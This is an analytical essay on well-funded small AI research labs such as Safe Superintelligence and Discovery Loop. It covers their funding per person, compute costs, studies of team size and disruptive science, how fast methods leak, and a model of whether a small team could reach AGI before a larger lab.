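Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. It has no revenue and has kept its research secret. On LinkedIn, 33 people listed it as their employer in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), a Chinese report on its deal with Nvidia. Its finances are unclear. Sutskever said in November 2025 that it had raised $3 billion, but by July the data company PitchBook counted $7 billion. Nvidia then made a further investment, which several newspapers put at $5 billion.

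Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three colleagues from Google. Four months later, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion. It is building AI agents that propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again, starting with its own machine-learning research. The agents have run more than 5,000 of these loops, according to Reuters' *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026).

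Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, wants to train large models on less data. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion more by October, without a product to sell. The table compares these companies with Carmack's Keen Technologies.

| Company | Staff | Money raised | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About 33 | $7 billion before Nvidia's investment | $210 million |
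| Flapping Airplanes | About 24 | $1.18 billion | $49 million |
| Discovery Loop | 43 | $1.2 billion | $28 million |
| Keen Technologies | 6 | $20 million | $3 million |

Other neolabs have raised similar amounts. AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion when it was four months old (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the investors, describes an early round of $650 million for a company that wants AI to improve itself. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started with $2 billion, is unusual in having products, and its annualized revenue has reportedly reached $100 million.

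### What the money buys

Salaries probably account for a small part of the money raised. If Discovery Loop paid each of its 43 people $2 million a year, the total would be $86 million, or 7 per cent of what it raised. Most of the rest presumably goes on compute.

Sutskever's rule about seven to ten days helps explain why small groups raise so much. In ten days, one modern chip does about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, for $480. A thousand chips running for ten days cost $480,000 and do slightly more computation than it took to train GPT-3. One chip could do the same work for the same money, but it would take 27 years. A large budget therefore lets researchers see the result of a big experiment while they still remember why they ran it. Running experiments of this size one after another for a year costs about $17.5 million.

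Dean writes that Discovery Loop already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports his claim that his team's productivity per person is at least ten times what he has seen elsewhere, but he hasn't published the measurements. If agents do much of the work, the company's headcount of 43 understates how much labour it uses.

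Money also gives researchers time. SSI doesn't plan to sell anything soon, so nobody has to leave the research to fix a product or answer customers. Carmack wanted the same freedom, and $20 million was enough to fund six people for several years.

Founders also want to be able to scale up an idea once they have found it. In July 2026, SSI said that its research had become "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's investment would increase its compute tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI co-founder Daniel Levy: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer". This is compatible with Sutskever's claim eight months earlier that the age of scaling was over, because he always accepted that a finished system would need more compute than the research did. An inventor who agrees with him should therefore expect to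 need a big computer before long.

At $2 per chip-hour, Discovery Loop's entire $1.2 billion would buy about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice what Grok 4's training used in 2025. SSI's $7 billion would buy ten training runs the size of Grok 4's. So Discovery Loop could not afford to compete with the frontier labs by training ever larger LLMs, and has to hope that better methods will make up the difference.

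### Whether they need as much as they raise

How much founders raise also depends on how much investors offer. For $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, the owners of Flapping Airplanes give up about a sixth of the company, if the valuation includes the new money. The valuation had quadrupled in nine months. Founders who can get money on those terms may well take more than they need, in case the offers stop. Investors have few results to judge, so they are largely paying for reputation. Jeff Dean would have had no trouble raising money for a much cheaper plan.

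The sums may also overstate what these groups receive. Investors sometimes pay in stages as a company meets its targets, and Musk's pledge to OpenAI shows that a backer may give much less than promised. Some of the money also returns to investors that are suppliers, which may invest partly to secure a customer. Nvidia is investing in SSI, which will use Nvidia's chips. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its compute for at least the first year.

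We also don't hear about the groups that ask for little money. A researcher who needs $50,000 for chips can pay for them out of savings, and newspapers don't report it.

Still, I don't think the sceptical reading explains everything. Flapping Airplanes is betting on efficiency. Its co-founder Asher Spector argues that with so much money going into infrastructure, making every chip 10 per cent more productive would be worth a great deal. For OpenAI's $50 billion of compute in 2026, that would be about $5 billion. A small improvement is worth billions only to someone who already spends tens of billions, so an efficient method makes large budgets more useful instead of replacing them.

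Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* goes further, arguing that even the smartest approach won't work without billions in infrastructure, and that the giants may buy promising start-ups that run short. That is a reasonable forecast for companies that want to build the best system, but the first GPT shows that an important idea can be found without billions. The founders' fundraising is good evidence that they expect to need a lot of compute soon after a discovery, but weak evidence that nobody could make one without that much compute.

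### Small teams and disruptive ideas

The best-known research on team size seems to favour small groups. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether later work treated each one as a fresh start or as a continuation of what came before. For a paper, the measure is

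D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works it cites, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the older works. D runs from −1 to 1. If *a* is 60, *b* is 10 and *c* is 30, then D is 0.5, and the paper has largely replaced its predecessors.

As teams grew from one person to fifty, their papers fell by about 70 percentiles in the ranking by disruption score (D), their patents by 30 and their software by 50. Much of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in small and large teams, so differences between the scientists don't fully explain it. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas.

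Later critics found problems with the measure. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that papers now have longer reference lists, which lowers D for reasons unrelated to originality. Suppose 20 of the 60 papers in the example above had longer reference lists and also cited an older work. D would drop from 0.5 to 0.1, though the paper being measured was the same. When Petersen and colleagues allowed for this, the effect of team size was very small, and above about eight authors it reversed. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues showed that papers with no recorded references automatically get a perfect score, because *b* and *c* are then zero. They used this flaw to question a related finding that science has become less disruptive over time. The flaw could also exaggerate the advantage of small teams, if short notes and incomplete records tend to have few authors.

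Even if the original result is right, Wu and colleagues counted people, not money, so a student with a laptop counts the same as an employee with a thousand chips. The transformer paper had eight authors and the multi-token prediction paper had five, but the second took about 10,000 times as much computation.

Among papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. The researchers suggested that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that teams feel bound to carry out the plan they described. Something similar might happen to a neolab with a billion dollars from investors, but venture capital works differently from government grants, and nobody has tested this.

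### Who would profit from a cheap discovery

If someone does find an important method cheaply and publishes it, AI companies can put it to use very quickly. Google's researchers described the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it within a year. Keller Jordan and colleagues described Muon in December 2024, and by February 2025 Moonshot had published a much larger model trained with it. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but its lead over DeepSeek still lasted only four months.

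Other industries are a little slower. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American firms. Rivals usually learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and learned within about a year how a new one worked.

A company can hide a training method better than most inventions, because customers see only what the model produces. But trade-secret law doesn't stop others from using the same idea if they discover it independently, and employees take what they know to their next jobs. Patents require the inventor to publish the method. Google holds a patent on the transformer, but its rivals still use the design.

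An idea simple enough for one person to plausibly discover is also hard to protect. If an insight fits on the back of an envelope, as Carmack expects, anyone who knows it could pass it on in a conversation. Practical knowledge, such as how to prepare data or keep ten thousand chips running, spreads more slowly, but large labs have more of it.

Small teams can keep secrets more easily because fewer people can leak them. To take invented numbers, if each person who knows a secret has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for three years is 74 per cent with five people and 7 per cent with 43. Raising money makes secrecy harder, however, because investors want to see what they are paying for. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to buy it. 智东西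 reports that Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI after looking closely at SSI's confidential research.

When an idea is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to use it. David Teece made this argument in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), using the CT scanner as an example. The British company EMI invented the scanner but had little experience of selling and servicing medical equipment. Within eight years of entering the American market, it had left the business to competitors such as General Electric. In AI, the other things needed are chips, data and customers.

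Inventors may still do well personally. Jordan took a job at OpenAI, and in 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, through a deal with his start-up that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. On average, though, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators in the American economy have kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value they created since 1948. If AGI were worth a trillion dollars, that share would be $22 billion, and even Carmack's 2 per cent chance of earning it would be worth $440 million, 22 times what he raised. So the bet can make sense for an investor even if nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

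### When a richer rival overtakes

Whether the discoverer can also build the first AGI depends on how long training takes and how soon a rival learns the method. Suppose that the discoverer's chips need *T* years for the training run, that a rival has *k* times as many chips, and that the rival learns the method *d* years after the run begins. The rival then finishes after *d* + *T*/*k* years, so the discoverer wins only if

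T < d + T/k

When *k* is large, the last term is tiny, and the discoverer has to finish before the secret gets out. The table assumes a team with 100 chips, a lab with 100,000 and a secret that lasts one year.

| Training needed | Team's time | Lab's time | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (a human childhood) | 87 days | 2 hours | The team |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 years | 21 hours | The lab |
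| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 240 years | 87 days | The lab |

The small team wins only if AGI needs little more computation than a brain performs while growing up. If AGI needs ten times as much, the team must keep its secret for well over two years.

Large labs may be slow to move chips away from LLMs that earn money, which would lengthen *d*. An early AGI could also help its makers improve it, as Yudkowsky expected, in which case a lead of a few months would be enough. But a clearly superior result would attract the labs' attention. The table also omits the cost of the team's experiments before the final run.

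A discoverer who wants to finish first can raise money before anyone else learns the method. In the last row, the team would need about 19,000 chips to finish ahead of the lab. The run would cost about $400 million, a third of what Discovery Loop raised in its first round.
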